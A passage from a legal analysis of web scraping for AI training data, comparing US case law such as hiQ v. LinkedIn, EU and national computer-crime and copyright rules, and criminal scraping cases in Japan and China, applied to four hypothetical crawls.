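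LinkedIn relied on Power Ventures, where the same court had found that access became unauthorized after Facebook's letter. Berzon answered that the data in that case sat behind Facebook's usernames and passwords, whereas anyone with a browser could see what hiQ took. She also rejected the argument from the word "nonpublic" that had persuaded Judge Breyer in the 3Taps case. She wrote that Congress had added the word to the offence about government computers so that an agency with a public website could still protect its other machines, and that nothing about private websites could be inferred from its absence elsewhere. Finally, she cited the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

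The most serious weakness in Berzon's reasoning concerns footnote 8 of Van Buren, where the Supreme Court declined to say what counts as a gate. Berzon treated Van Buren as support for her view, but her view depends on public pages having no gate. If a written notice can be a gate, LinkedIn put one in front of hiQ on May 23, 2017. A court in another circuit could therefore follow Van Buren and still rule for LinkedIn.

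The distinction between a ban and a lack of authorization is also open to challenge. In the second Nosal case, the Ninth Circuit had said that "without authorization" means without permission. A customer banned from a shop does not have permission to enter it. Berzon replied that the earlier case concerned a private computer that nobody could use without an account. That is true, but it does not explain why the words should mean something different on a public site.

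According to Chen's 2022 order, LinkedIn was blocking hiQ's scrapers at rates of 99% or more in spring 2017. Barrett's question was whether a user could enter, and those scrapers nearly always could not. Berzon, however, treated blocks as a form of selective ban. She summed up the offence as circumventing a computer's "generally applicable rules regarding access permissions", such as a username and password requirement. That wording seems to exclude a block on one company's addresses, but it is much less clear whether it excludes a CAPTCHA that every visitor must pass.

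On balance, her reading of the statute is more convincing than her use of Van Buren. Her reading explains why the offence resembles burglary, and it protects ordinary readers from prosecution for opening a page that its owner has told them not to open. Van Buren is compatible with this reading but does not require it.

The ruling also has limits. Berzon held only that hiQ had raised a serious question, and she wrote that accessing public data was "likely" not an offence. The decision came from one federal appeals court and binds only trial judges in California and the other western states, although many large platforms have their headquarters in California and often sue there. The judges also stressed that website owners could still try other claims against scrapers, including trespass to chattels, copyright infringement, misappropriation, unjust enrichment, breach of contract and breach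 of privacy.

LinkedIn warned the court that a ruling for hiQ would push companies to put public pages behind passwords. The judges were more worried that letting a company decide who may use data that it does not own and otherwise makes public might create "information monopolies". Both concerns apply to AI training data. For example, a forum that cannot use the CFAA to keep crawlers off its public threads has a reason to put them behind a login.

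### How hiQ lost the case

hiQ had almost stopped doing business by the time it won these rulings. The injunction had not reassured its investors or clients. All its employees left, and it wound down its operations in 2018, though it kept its servers running into 2019 to complete existing contracts. On August 1, 2022, less than four months after the second appeal ruling, Chen dissolved the injunction because hiQ no longer had a business to protect.

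The evidence he then considered was much less favourable to hiQ than the short 2017 record. hiQ had been trying to get round LinkedIn's general defences since May 2014. It bought access to many IP addresses, varied the delays between requests and made its bots behave like human visitors. It also paid contractors ("turkers") to log in and check by hand that profiles belonged to its clients' employees. When LinkedIn restricted the turkers' real accounts, hiQ told them to create fake ones.

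hiQ had accepted LinkedIn's User Agreement, which forbids scraping, when it bought advertising and subscriptions on the site. Its chief executive had received an email quoting the relevant clause by 2015. Most visitors to a public page never agree to anything, but hiQ had, and that gave LinkedIn a contract claim that the CFAA rulings did not affect.

Chen ruled on that claim in the autumn of 2022, and lawyers have described the result differently. Proskauer's *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Proposed Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case* (2022) reports a ruling that hiQ had broken the agreement both by scraping and by creating fake accounts, subject to its equitable defences. One such defence is that LinkedIn gave up its right to complain by tolerating the scraping. The law firm ZwillGen (2022) emphasises that Chen found hiQ liable only for the turkers' fake accounts. The two descriptions are compatible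 because, although the agreement prohibited scraping, hiQ could still have asked a jury to excuse the scraping, but not the fake accounts.

Chen also penalised hiQ for losing evidence by letting its accounts with several cloud providers lapse, including those that stored its client and scraping data. He refused to throw out LinkedIn's own CFAA claim, which hiQ said had come too late, and it would have gone to trial.

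In December 2022 the companies asked the court to approve hiQ Labs and LinkedIn's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Consent Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2022). hiQ agreed to delete its scraping code and LinkedIn data, and to accept a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on automated access, "whether logged in to a LinkedIn account or not". It conceded that LinkedIn had lost at least $5,000 through unauthorized access, and that LinkedIn could establish liability under the CFAA based on hiQ's data collection practices and its use of fake accounts to reach password-protected pages.

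hiQ won a legal point about public pages but lost the lawsuit, and in the settlement it gave up the right to scrape pages that the Ninth Circuit had thought open to it. The concessions prove little about the law, because hiQ had no business left and made them to end the case. They bind only the two parties and those acting with hiQ. Farella Braun + Martel's *What Recent Rulings in 'hiQ v. LinkedIn' and Other Cases Say* points out that LinkedIn never asked Chen to decide a CFAA claim in its favour before trial. The firm had represented hiQ, so it has an interest in a narrow reading, but Chen's order supports the firm on this point.

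### The Justice Department's charging policy

Van Buren and hiQ concern what the statute means, but prosecutors can also decide not to use it. On May 19, 2022, a month after the second hiQ ruling, the Department of Justice announced a new policy on CFAA charges. Under its best-known part, prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research, which means access solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw.

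The Justice Department's revised charging policy matters for scraping because of how it treats contracts. Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022) explains that the department will not prosecute most cases in which a person merely exceeded what a contract allowed. Some of the announcement's examples resemble those the Nosal judges gave. Others are closer to scraping, such as using a pseudonym on a social network that bans them, opening a fictional account on a hiring website, or breaking an access restriction in a site's terms of service. None of these is enough by itself for a charge.

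The policy offers some reassurance to an engineer who scrapes through an account against its terms, but less to one who has received a cease-and-desist letter. Prosecutors may treat access as unauthorized once the owner has expressly withdrawn permission in writing and the recipient has understood it. In the western states, hiQ would provide a defense to such a charge for open pages, but not for pages behind a login.

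A policy of this kind also gives weaker protection than a statute or a court ruling, because it directs only the department's own staff and the department can change or withdraw it without asking Congress. The department has archived the 2022 announcement online with a warning that its contents may be outdated. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so an engineer who relies on today's policy could be prosecuted after it changes. JD Supra's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* notes that the policy has no effect on civil claims, which are the kind scrapers have usually faced.

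### Logins, fake accounts and the $5,000 loss

Two sets of civil disputes show how much of the statute survived for website owners. Both involve pages behind a login.

Ryanair, the Irish budget airline, sued the travel site Booking.com in Delaware in September 2020 for collecting data from its website. Ryanair had sent letters telling Booking to stop, and argued that Booking therefore had no authorization to use any part of the site. At the trial in July 2024, the dispute centred on myRyanair, the password-protected customer section. Donoghue and Fuga, who were on Ryanair's trial team, write in *District Court Ruling Offers Insight into Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2024) that Booking had reached this section through a third-party partner. The jury unanimously found Booking vicariously liable, meaning responsible for what another company did on its behalf.

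That finding is relevant to any AI developer that pays a contractor to collect data, because the developer may still face the risk if it directs the work.

The jury put Ryanair's loss at exactly $5,000, the minimum for a claim. In *Ryanair v. Booking CFAA Trial Ends with Strangest Possible Outcome*, McCarthy noted that Booking would have won had the figure been one cent lower. In the later *Court Overturns a Bad Jury Verdict Against Scraping* (2025), he blamed a confusing jury instruction. On January 22, 2025, Judge William Bryson overturned the verdict, holding that Ryanair had failed to prove "at least $5,000 of loss attributable to Booking.com" (quoted in Irish Legal News, *Judge overturns Ryanair's US court win against Booking.com*, 2025). He added that a new trial might follow if an appeal court disagreed with him about loss.

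Ryanair appealed to the Third Circuit. In a July 2025 brief to that court, *Ryanair DAC v. Booking.com* (2025), the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press warned that the trial court's interpretation of the statute would harm data journalists, who also scrape websites.

The loss requirement seemed easy to meet in 2001, when the First Circuit counted what EF had spent on an investigation that found no harm. Van Buren made it harder to meet. The Ninth Circuit read Barrett's remarks about technological harms in that case as a condition of any private claim, and noted that LinkedIn had alleged no such harm from the scraping of public profiles. Money spent investigating a scraper that did no damage is hard to describe as a technological harm, although the statute's definition of loss includes such costs.

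Bryson's words "attributable to Booking.com" point to a further difficulty, because a large site spends money on keeping out scrapers in general. LinkedIn has a team for this and blocks tens of millions of attempts a day, and most of that cost would remain if any one scraper disappeared. If the motorcycle forum pays its technician $60 an hour, it would need records of about 84 hours of work on this one crawler within a year to reach $5,000. A volunteer-run forum would struggle to show that. The basic crime requires no loss, so Bryson's ruling would not help an engineer facing charges.

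Website owners now prefer to challenge scraping that allegedly relies on fake accounts, as LinkedIn's recent lawsuits show. In January 2025 LinkedIn sued Proxycurl, accusing it of creating hundreds of thousands of fake accounts and scraping millions of member profiles, as Pollock (2025) reported in *LinkedIn files lawsuit against data scraping company*. Proxycurl shut down in July. In October LinkedIn sued ProAPIs and its chief executive over more than a million alleged fake accounts. The Record's *LinkedIn sues software company allegedly scraping data from millions of profiles* reports LinkedIn's claim that ProAPIs charged customers up to $15,000 a month for the data. The complaint cites federal and California law on unauthorized computer access, according to Tech Newsday's *LinkedIn sues ProAPIs for using one million fake accounts* (2025). By December the two sides were exploring an early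 settlement.

Fake accounts strengthen a plaintiff's case against a scraper. The scraper has to accept the terms of service to open each account, so the contract claim is strong. The pages are behind a login, so the scraper cannot use hiQ's argument that they were open to the public. A company that opens a million accounts under false names will also find it hard to argue that it thought it had permission.

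Whether scraping through fake accounts is hacking is less certain than LinkedIn claims in its complaints. LinkedIn's own system issued the accounts, and the gate is up for a user with a working password. The access was wrongful because the operator lied about who was behind the account. That lie breaches a contractual rule, and Barrett left open whether such a rule can be a gate. A court might say that LinkedIn gave permission only to a person who did not exist, and never to the real operator. That argument is stronger if LinkedIn had already closed the operator's earlier accounts, because Power Ventures then applies almost directly.

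LinkedIn has had little need to resolve the point. Its vice-president for legal affairs, Sarah Wight, told DIGIT that all its lawsuits against scrapers had ended in "a judgment prohibiting scraping". But hiQ consented to its judgment, and Bloomberg Government's *LinkedIn's War Against Bot Scrapers Ramps Up as AI Gets Smarter* reports that Proxycurl closed instead of fighting. Small companies give in when a defence would cost more than the business is worth. These outcomes are good evidence that the threat of a lawsuit works, but not of how judges interpret the CFAA.

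### The four crawls at the end of 2025

The law had changed most for crawl B, in which the developer keeps copying open threads after receiving the forum's letter. In 2016 the advice was to stop. By the end of 2025, a developer sued in California could cite hiQ, and the forum would probably lose a CFAA claim. In Boston or Atlanta the same developer would have a reasonable argument but no binding decision to support it. According to the Ninth Circuit, Van Buren abrogated the earlier rulings from those regions that let a contract or policy define the offence, which makes it harder for an owner to rely on them. Footnote 8 of Van Buren still leaves open whether written limits can make access unauthorized without a technical barrier, and if they can, a letter is the strongest candidate. The developer would also need to check whether any of its staff had ever accepted the forum's terms, since LinkedIn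 beat hiQ on a breach of contract claim.

Crawl A, which involved open pages and no objection, was already reasonably safe in 2016 and later became safer. After Van Buren, the First Circuit's old remark about an "explicit statement" on a website no longer carried much weight, so a notice against scraping at the bottom of a page was unlikely to make an ordinary crawl a crime.

Crawl C, in which the developer switches addresses, disguises its crawler and solves CAPTCHAs, had been the worst of the four, but it now divides into two parts. hiQ also switched addresses and imitated human visitors, and the Ninth Circuit still upheld an order that LinkedIn remove its barriers. Evading an address block on otherwise public pages may therefore be lawful under the CFAA in the western states. But the court worked from an early record and wrote little about hiQ's evasion, so a later court with a full record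 could treat the evasion differently.

The CAPTCHA is a greater legal risk for the developer. The forum shows it to every visitor, so it looks more like a generally applicable rule than a ban on one company. The developer can reply that a CAPTCHA tests whether a visitor is human, not whether they have permission, and that any member of the public can pass it. No ruling discussed here settles the question. A careful lawyer would still have advised against crawl C, partly because getting past a CAPTCHA can also lead to claims under anti-circumvention law.

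Van Buren made a criminal conviction much less likely in crawl D, because the developer's account gives it access to the threads and what it did wrong was use that account in a way the terms forbid. The Justice Department's policy also made prosecution less likely while it was in effect. But the forum's contract claim was as strong as ever, and the developer had ticked the box accepting the terms.

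As in 2016, the risk in crawl D comes from opening a second account after the forum has shut the developer out. If the developer did so under an invented name, their position would now be similar to that of Proxycurl and ProAPIs, and hiQ would not be a defence because the threads were never open to the public.

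## 2001 to 2026: European offences of illegal access and data extraction

Congress never specified whether hacking requires bypassing a technical barrier, so US judges had to decide. European governments argued over the same point when they drafted common rules on computer crime, and agreed to let each country choose. As a result, a crawl that is lawful in Germany may be an offence in France.

### The Budapest Convention

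The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), a treaty usually called the Budapest Convention, requires each country that joins to make it a crime to enter all or part of a computer system intentionally and "without right" (Article 2). A country may limit the offence to cases where the offender infringed a security measure, meant to obtain data or had some other dishonest intent, or entered a computer connected to another one. The Council is an organisation of European states, separate from the European Union, but some countries outside Europe, including the United States, have joined the treaty.

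According to an explanatory report from the Council of Europe, these options were a response to critics of a broad offence, who had objected that some intrusions create no danger and that others have exposed security flaws. The report also says that the owner of a public website implicitly consents to visits from other web users, and that using a bot to find and retrieve information is not in itself "without right".

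The report is guidance and does not bind courts, but it supports crawl A, in which the developer copies open pages and nobody objects. It gives less support to crawl B, where the forum has sent a letter, because the report relies on the owner's consent, which the owner can withdraw. In hiQ, by contrast, Judge Berzon reasoned that nobody needs permission to read a public page, so a letter could not take permission away.

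### Directive 2013/40/EU

European Union members have more detailed rules in *Directive 2013/40/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013). A directive sets out what national laws must achieve and leaves the wording to governments. This one sets minimum rules, so a country may punish more than the Directive requires but not less. Governments had until September 4, 2015 to comply. Denmark does not take part.

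Article 3 of the Directive requires countries to punish intentional access without right, but only where the offender infringes a security measure and the case is not minor. Access is "without right" if national law does not permit it, or if it is "not authorised by the owner or by another right holder of the system". The Directive does not define a security measure. A login is clearly one, and a CAPTCHA or an address block might be. Robots.txt is hard to describe as one because it does not block access. Under the Directive's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its aims, a case may be minor if the damage or risk is insignificant. A slow crawl of pages that anyone can read might well qualify.

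The Directive's other main offences fit scraping badly. Article 4 covers seriously hindering a system, for example by sending it data. An operator who deliberately overwhelmed the motorcycle forum's server could commit this offence, but one request per second would be far too slow to do so. Article 5 covers deleting, damaging, altering or suppressing data, or making it inaccessible, and copying does none of these. Article 6 covers the interception of non-public transmissions. A crawler does not intercept the pages it collects, because the server sends them to it. The Directive therefore does not oblige any country to punish copying data in itself.

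The maximum sentence for each of these offences must be at least two years in prison. For the two interference offences, it must be at least three years if the offender used a tool made mainly for that purpose to affect a significant number of systems, and at least five years if the offender acted within a criminal organisation, caused serious damage or attacked critical infrastructure.

Article 10 also makes companies liable for offences that someone in a leading position commits for their benefit, and for offences that an employee commits because a manager failed to supervise. Penalties must include fines, and countries may add measures such as a ban on doing business or a court-ordered closure of the company. The engineer who ran the crawler can still be prosecuted. Article 12 requires each country to claim jurisdiction over offences against systems on its territory, wherever the offender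 is, so a developer in California that crawls a server in Frankfurt has to consider German law.

Under Recital 17, breaching a user policy or terms of service should not lead to criminal liability if the breach is the only reason for calling the access unauthorized. US courts took years to resolve the same question. A recital guides interpretation but does not create a rule. This one also applies only "in the context of this Directive", so it may not limit a country whose own offence goes further than the Directive's minimum.

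### Germany and the Modern Solution case

Section 202a of the German Criminal Code stays close to that minimum. It punishes anyone who, without authority, overcomes protection to gain access to data that is not meant for them and is specially secured against unauthorized access. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Ordinary scraping of open web pages falls outside this offence, since those pages are meant for everybody and have no protection to overcome. Whether other scraping is an offence depends largely on how weak a protection can be and still count. The courts took a severe view in the Modern Solution case, accepting weak protection as enough, and Scherschel's *Federal Constitutional Court rejects appeal in Modern Solution case* follows the case through every court.

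In 2021 a freelance programmer was investigating a problem with a customer's software. Modern Solution, a company in Gladbeck, made the software to connect small online shops to large ones such as Otto and Kaufland. In one of the program files he found an unencrypted password, identical in every customer's copy, that opened a database on the company's servers. The database held the names, addresses and account details of about 700,000 shoppers. The company was uncooperative, so he told a blogger about the flaw to put pressure on the company. Modern Solution then fixed the flaw and reported him and the blogger to the police. In October 2021 officers searched the programmer's home and confiscated his work equipment.

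The local court in Jülich at first refused to hear the case because it thought the data had no effective protection. The regional court in Aachen overruled it in July 2023, holding that a password is sufficient protection. In January 2024 the Jülich court convicted the programmer and, according to Scherschel in *Modern Solution*, imposed a fine of 3,000 euros. The defence had argued that the data was meant for anyone working on the customer's behalf, because Modern Solution had given the customer the password. The judge replied that protection is sufficient if it is "not easy for everyone" to get round.

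The prosecution spent much of the trial trying to prove that the programmer had decompiled the software, that is, converted it back into readable code. He said he had simply opened the file in a text editor. The judge thought the difference did not matter, and the Aachen court agreed when it dismissed his appeal in November 2024. In July 2025 the higher court in Cologne found no legal error. On September 15 the Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear his complaint and gave no reasons, so the conviction is final, but Germany's highest court has not endorsed the lower courts' reasoning.

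The Aachen judges had good grounds to treat a weak password as a protection, because section 202a requires the owner to have secured the data but sets no standard for how well. The defence's other argument was stronger for the customer's own records than for those of other shops, which were plainly not meant for the programmer. The judges also said he could have avoided liability by stopping as soon as he realised he could see other people's data. That reading is generous, because a person commits the offence by gaining access, but it gives people who come across exposed data by accident a rule they can follow.

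The ruling matters to scrapers because apps and web pages often contain keys, which work like passwords and let the app or page fetch data from a server. A scraper can copy such a key and request the same data directly. After Modern Solution, a developer cannot safely assume that a key left in plain view is free to use.

In November 2024 the German justice ministry accepted that section 202a can deter socially desirable security research and proposed an exemption for it in a draft bill (BMJ, 2024). In August 2026 the German computing society, the Gesellschaft für Informatik (2026), was still complaining that the law criminalised people who look for flaws in order to report them. The exemption would do little for AI developers, because collecting training data is not security research.

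### France and the United Kingdom, where no security measure is needed

Article 323-1 of the French Criminal Code punishes anyone who "fraudulently" enters a data processing system or remains in one. In practice this means knowing that one has no right to be there. The offence does not require the offender to overcome any protection. A law of January 2023 raised the maximum penalty from two years in prison and a fine of 60,000 euros to three years and 100,000 euros.

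The offence was tested in 2012, when a blogger known as Bluetouff used a complex Google search to find documents belonging to ANSES, the French agency for food, environmental and workplace safety. The documents were on a network that normally required a password, but a technical fault had left them open. He downloaded 7.7 gigabytes through a private network connection in Panama, used some of the material in an article about legionnaires' disease and passed documents to a colleague. He told the police that he had arrived in the agency's network by mistake, but admitted that he had then moved up through its folders to the home page, where he saw that visitors had to log in.

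The Tribunal de grande instance de Créteil acquitted him. The Paris Court of Appeal partly reversed the acquittal in February 2014. It found that he had not entered the system fraudulently, because he got in through the agency's own fault, but that he had remained there fraudulently once he knew about the login. It also convicted him of stealing the files and fined him 3,000 euros.

His lawyers appealed to the Cour de cassation (2015), France's highest criminal court. They argued that an owner who leaves data unprotected must forbid access with a clear and specific warning, and that a login on the home page does not show whether files elsewhere are confidential. They also pointed out that the appeal judges had described the same files as freely accessible and as "obviously protected". On the theft charge, they argued that the agency had lost nothing because it still had its files. The court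 upheld the conviction in one short paragraph, finding that he had stayed in the system after discovering that it was protected and had taken data without the owner's consent.

The court did not answer the lawyers' best point, that the files had no protection when he found them. But its judgment makes clear that a technical gap in the owner's defences does not excuse someone who understood that the owner left it unintentionally. The Aachen judges made a similar remark in the Modern Solution case. In both cases, the person's guilt depended on what he did after he understood the situation.

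The reasoning in Bluetouff's case is hard to apply to a crawler. A program that follows a link into an exposed folder may also store a copy of the site's login page without any person noticing it. The developer's position changes once an employee reads the crawl records or the site's operator complains. A developer that then keeps the files and trains on them would be closer to Bluetouff than to an innocent visitor.

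Prosecutors charged Bluetouff with theft partly because French law then had no separate offence of copying data. Parliament created one in November 2014 by widening article 323-3. The article, as quoted in course notes from Université Paris-Saclay, now punishes fraudulently extracting, holding, copying or transmitting data from a system with up to five years in prison and a fine of 150,000 euros. Taking data carries a heavier maximum penalty than entering the system. Judges have also applied the offence beyond break-ins. In March 2026 the Tribunal de Paris (2026) treated it as covering machines that recorded the identification numbers of mobile phones, reasoning that each phone is a data processing system.

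The word "holds" could also affect developers that never run a crawler. A developer that only downloaded someone else's archive has a good defence to a charge of unauthorized access, but a weaker one under article 323-3 if it knows that the supplier took the data by fraud. Germany's comparable offence, section 202d, covers acquiring data that someone else obtained illegally, but only if the data is not generally accessible and the person acquiring it intends to profit or cause harm.

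French website owners and their competitors also have civil remedies. In May 2025 the Paris Court of Appeal ruled against Doctrine.fr, a legal search service that had gathered a huge collection of court judgments by means the court considered unlawful. Vogel & Vogel's *La condamnation de Doctrine.fr* (2025) explains that the established legal publishers, including Dalloz and LexisNexis, had sued in 2018 for unfair competition. The court found that the size of the collection, one of the service's main selling points, had disturbed their market and damaged their image.

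The United Kingdom, which has left the EU, also has a broad offence. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits a crime by causing a computer to perform a function in order to gain access that he knows to be unauthorized, even if he infringes no security measure. The maximum sentence is two years. Access is unauthorized without the consent of someone entitled to control it, but consent can be implied. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), the High Court held that a company with an email address implicitly consents to receiving emails, but not to a flood of them intended to disrupt its system. The owner of a public website presumably consents to visitors in the same way, and a letter telling a developer to stop would be strong evidence that the developer knew the consent had ended.

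### Lawful access and the copyright exceptions

Bluetouff and the German programmer were not collecting data for an AI model, so their cases apply to AI developers only by analogy. Computer crime law may affect developers more often through copyright. A 2019 EU directive created two copyright exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns and other information. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural institutions copy works to mine them for scientific research. Article 4 lets anyone, including a company training a model, copy works for mining unless the rights holder has reserved this use. Both exceptions apply only if the miner has lawful access to the work. A developer covered by neither exception generally needs a licence for each protected work it copies, because EU law has no general fair use defence.

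Germany implemented the exceptions in sections 60d and 44b of its Copyright Act. *Verhältnis von Data Crawling und Urheberrecht im Hochschulkontext* (Knecht, 2026), a guidance paper for universities, reads "lawful access" broadly online, so that anyone may mine a work that is freely available without a technical protection measure or paywall. Lawful access does not cover works behind a login or paywall that the miner has no right to pass, or obviously illegal sources such as pirate file-sharing platforms. To reserve rights in an online work, the rights holder must use a machine-readable form. Robots.txt is the usual method, and the EU's voluntary code of practice for AI models commits its signatories to follow it. In Knecht's view, a sentence in the terms of service is not enough.

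A developer that commits a computer crime could therefore lose the copyright exception. The clearest example is a developer that uses somebody else's password to collect articles. If that is an offence, a court could hardly call the access lawful for copyright purposes. The publisher would not need to wait for a conviction, because a civil court can decide for itself whether access was lawful. A developer might lose the exception even after an acquittal, because a criminal court must acquit someone who did not know that the access was unauthorized, but the copyright test does not mention knowledge.

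Article 3 of the directive refers to works to which the miner has "lawful access", while article 4 refers to "lawfully accessible works". A commercial developer could use this difference to argue that the forum's threads in crawl C are lawfully accessible, however the crawler got in, because anyone who passes the CAPTCHA can read them. Recital 18 is a serious obstacle to this argument because it limits the exception to works that the beneficiary has accessed lawfully.

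Breaking the terms of service is a harder case, because the user has a valid account. Golla and von Schönfeld (2019), in *Kratzen und Schürfen im Datenmilieu*, consider researchers who scrape Facebook while logged in, contrary to its rules. They say that the researchers have the right to see the content but lack permission to collect it by automated means, and conclude that the right to see it should be enough. German law prevents rights holders from excluding research mining by contract, and that rule would achieve little if a website could get the same result by defining automated access as unlawful. They concede that the official explanation of the law does not directly support this view.

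Their argument is convincing for non-commercial research but weaker for a company. The 2019 directive protects only the research exception against contrary contracts, and it lets rights holders opt out of commercial mining. A court would have less reason to excuse a commercial developer for breaking terms it had accepted.

Losing lawful access also affects companies and universities differently. A company already loses the exception for any work whose owner has validly opted out, so illegal access makes a difference to it only where a site has put up a barrier but has not opted out. Universities may ignore the opt-out for scientific research but still need lawful access, so a login they have no right to pass restricts them more than robots.txt does.

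The motorcycle forum may also have a claim in the EU that it would lack in the United States. EU law gives a database right, separate from copyright, to anyone who has invested substantially in collecting and presenting data. If the forum qualifies, it can object in its own name to large-scale copying. The mining exceptions also apply to this right, so the forum's claim would again depend on whether the scraper had lawful access and whether the forum had opted out.

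### The four crawls under European law

| Crawl | Minimum offence under the Directive | Germany, section 202a | France, articles 323-1 and 323-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: open pages, no objection | No | No | No |
| B: open pages after a letter | No | No | Arguable |
| C: evading address blocks and CAPTCHAs | Yes, if these are security measures and the case is not minor | Arguable | Probable |
| D: account whose terms forbid scraping | No | No, while the account is valid | Arguable |

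German law is clearest on crawl B. A letter does not secure data, so the developer has no protection to overcome and does not commit the offence. The forum's terms of service would not help much either. Golla and von Schönfeld explain that conditions on an openly accessible German website normally do not bind visitors.

In France, the forum's letter is the kind of warning that Bluetouff's lawyers said an owner must give. The Cour de cassation did not adopt their test, and the cases differ because ANSES never meant to publish its files, while the forum publishes its threads to everyone. A French prosecutor would have to persuade a court that it is fraud for one company to read what all its competitors may read. The wording of article 323-1 allows that argument, but after hiQ a prosecutor in California could not say the same of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

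For crawl C, a German court might not regard an address block as special security because changing addresses is so easy, although the Jülich judge set a low standard. A CAPTCHA is more likely to qualify. The developer's best defence is again that any member of the public can pass it, so the threads are still meant for everybody. The forum would reply that it meant the threads for human readers only. French judges would not need to decide what counts as security, and the disguise would help prove that the developer knew it was unwelcome.

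In Crawl D, the developer could face prosecution in France despite Recital 17. The recital discourages prosecution for access that only breaks the terms, and the developer's access through its own account is authorized. But the recital mentions only access, and article 323-3 makes extraction a separate offence. A prosecutor could argue that the developer entered lawfully and then extracted the threads fraudulently, knowing that it had promised not to. In Germany, the developer did not overcome any security, because it used a password that the forum had issued to it. If the forum closes the account and the developer opens another under a false name, the threads are no longer meant for that developer. A German court would still have to decide whether tricking the forum into issuing a new password counts as overcoming its security.

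## 2010 to 2022: criminal cases against scrapers in Japan, China and South Korea

In East Asia, police and prosecutors have pursued people who built and ran crawlers, unlike the German programmer and the French blogger, who had found exposed data by accident. Japanese police arrested a man whose crawler worked at an ordinary speed, Chinese courts convicted companies and engineers, and South Korea's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of a founder whom a trial court had convicted on every charge.

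### Japan: the Okazaki library

In March 2010 a software engineer who borrowed about 100 books a year from the city library in Okazaki, in central Japan, grew frustrated with its page of new arrivals, which listed three months of purchases in alphabetical order, without dates. He wrote a crawler to read the entries once a day. His program then let him reserve a book if few people were waiting for it, or order it from Amazon if many were.

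The library's site began to fail within days. The library called the police, who arrested him on May 25 for obstructing its business. The police alleged that he had sent about 33,000 requests between April 2 and 15 and stopped the site from working. Japan's law on unauthorized access would have been hard to use, because it protects computers that have a password or similar control, and anyone could open the library's catalogue. *公立図書館サービスと情報通信技術の適用*, a study of technology in public libraries by Otani (大谷), reports that nobody had asked the man to stop, and that he learned of the failures only when the police came.

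His crawler was slow, sending about 2,400 requests a day, which takes 40 minutes at one request per second. The library's software, which a Mitsubishi Electric subsidiary had supplied, was at fault. It held a database connection open for ten minutes after each page request, so a crawler making one request per second would have had 600 connections open at once, and the system ran out of connections. The supplier identified the crawler as the trigger on March 19, but it did not examine its own software or explain the problem properly to the library.

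Prosecutors released the engineer on June 14, after nearly three weeks in custody, and suspended the prosecution. In Japan, a suspended prosecution means that prosecutors choose not to charge a suspect but do not clear him, and the engineer still has an arrest on his record. By the time of his release, investigators had accepted that he had not meant to attack the library. In November the library's director withdrew an earlier statement that the system had no defects, and the supplier apologised for the fault.

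Otani argues that the offence requires a suspect to know that his methods obstruct the business, and that the engineer had considered the load on the server and had no such intent. The argument is persuasive, but no judge ruled on it, so the case is better evidence of what police may do when a site fails than of what Japanese law forbids.

### China: article 285 and the early convictions

Article 285 of China's Criminal Law has punished the taking of data from ordinary computers since 2009. The offender must break state rules and obtain the data by intruding into a system or using "other technical means", and the circumstances must be serious. The threshold for seriousness is low. Under a 2011 interpretation by the country's highest court and prosecution office, illegal gains of 5,000 yuan or losses of 10,000 yuan are enough. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, or seven in especially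 serious cases. Because the law covers "other technical means", prosecutors in scraping cases do not have to prove a break-in of the usual kind.

The best-known early conviction of a scraper came in 2017. Shengpin, a technology company in Shanghai, copied video data from the servers of ByteDance, which runs the news app Toutiao. ByteDance's servers checked the identity of the device behind each request and limited how often a visitor could request data. Shengpin's crawler sent forged device identifiers to pass the check and disguised its browser type and IP address to avoid the limit. The Haidian District People's Court in Beijing convicted the company and several people who worked for it of illegally obtaining data from a computer system. It fined the company 200,000 yuan and gave the individuals prison terms of a year or less.

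ByteDance's loss was 20,000 yuan, about $3,000 at the time, which would fall short of the CFAA's threshold for a private claim. The court treated the forged identities as the wrongful means of getting the data, even though ByteDance published the videos for people to watch. By this reasoning, crawl C, which evades the forum's blocks and CAPTCHAs, is probably a crime in China even though anyone can read the threads. Crawling was common in ByteDance's industry. Guantao's *网络爬虫行为典型法律风险及案例全解析*, a law firm's survey of crawler cases, gives ByteDance's own Toutiao as an example of a platform that gets some of its news by crawling.

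A separate paragraph of article 285 makes it a crime to supply programs made for intrusion. In October 2021 Ding, who ran a technology company in Ma'anshan, bought the right to resell a crawler that got past the firewall of a short-video platform and collected its users' names and account identifiers. He sold it as a marketing tool and made tens of thousands of yuan in two months. In May 2022 a court in Wuxi gave him a suspended 18-month sentence. The national courts' case library added the case in 2024 as a reference for other judges.

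That year a Shanghai court applied the same offence to public data. According to MLex's *Court in China rules against unreasonable use of Web scraping* (2024), it convicted a man named Wang over a crawler that collected product data from the shopping app Dewu. Public availability is therefore a much weaker defence in China than in California after hiQ. The offence also covers people who write and sell scraping tools, whom the US cases rarely involved.

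Chinese courts have also punished people whose crawlers overloaded websites. In 2017 and 2018 a company that helped people to get home loans ran a program that automatically queried a city's residence-permit website. According to Architecture Digest's *Case Study*, the program overloaded the system, which served more than 50,000 users, and it was down for over an hour. The company's chief technology officer and a programmer said that they had collected only public information and had not known how much traffic the system could take. According to besthub.dev's *When Web Crawlers Cross the Line*, the court sentenced the officer to three years in prison and the programmer, who had followed his instructions, to 18 months. Both accounts are summaries on a site for programmers, so their details are less certain than those of the other cases. If they are accurate, the men's ignorance of the server's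 limits did not protect them, although the same ignorance should have protected the Okazaki engineer.

Prosecutors can often choose between offences. Xian (冼, 2024) studied crawler cases in *爬虫技术下非法获取计算机信息系统数据罪与侵犯著作权罪的关系* and found that courts do not treat illegal data access and criminal copyright infringement as mutually exclusive. Song (宋, 2021) argues in *滥用网络爬虫技术收集个人信息的刑法规制* that prosecutors should use the offence of infringing citizens' personal information when crawlers break through protections to collect that information.

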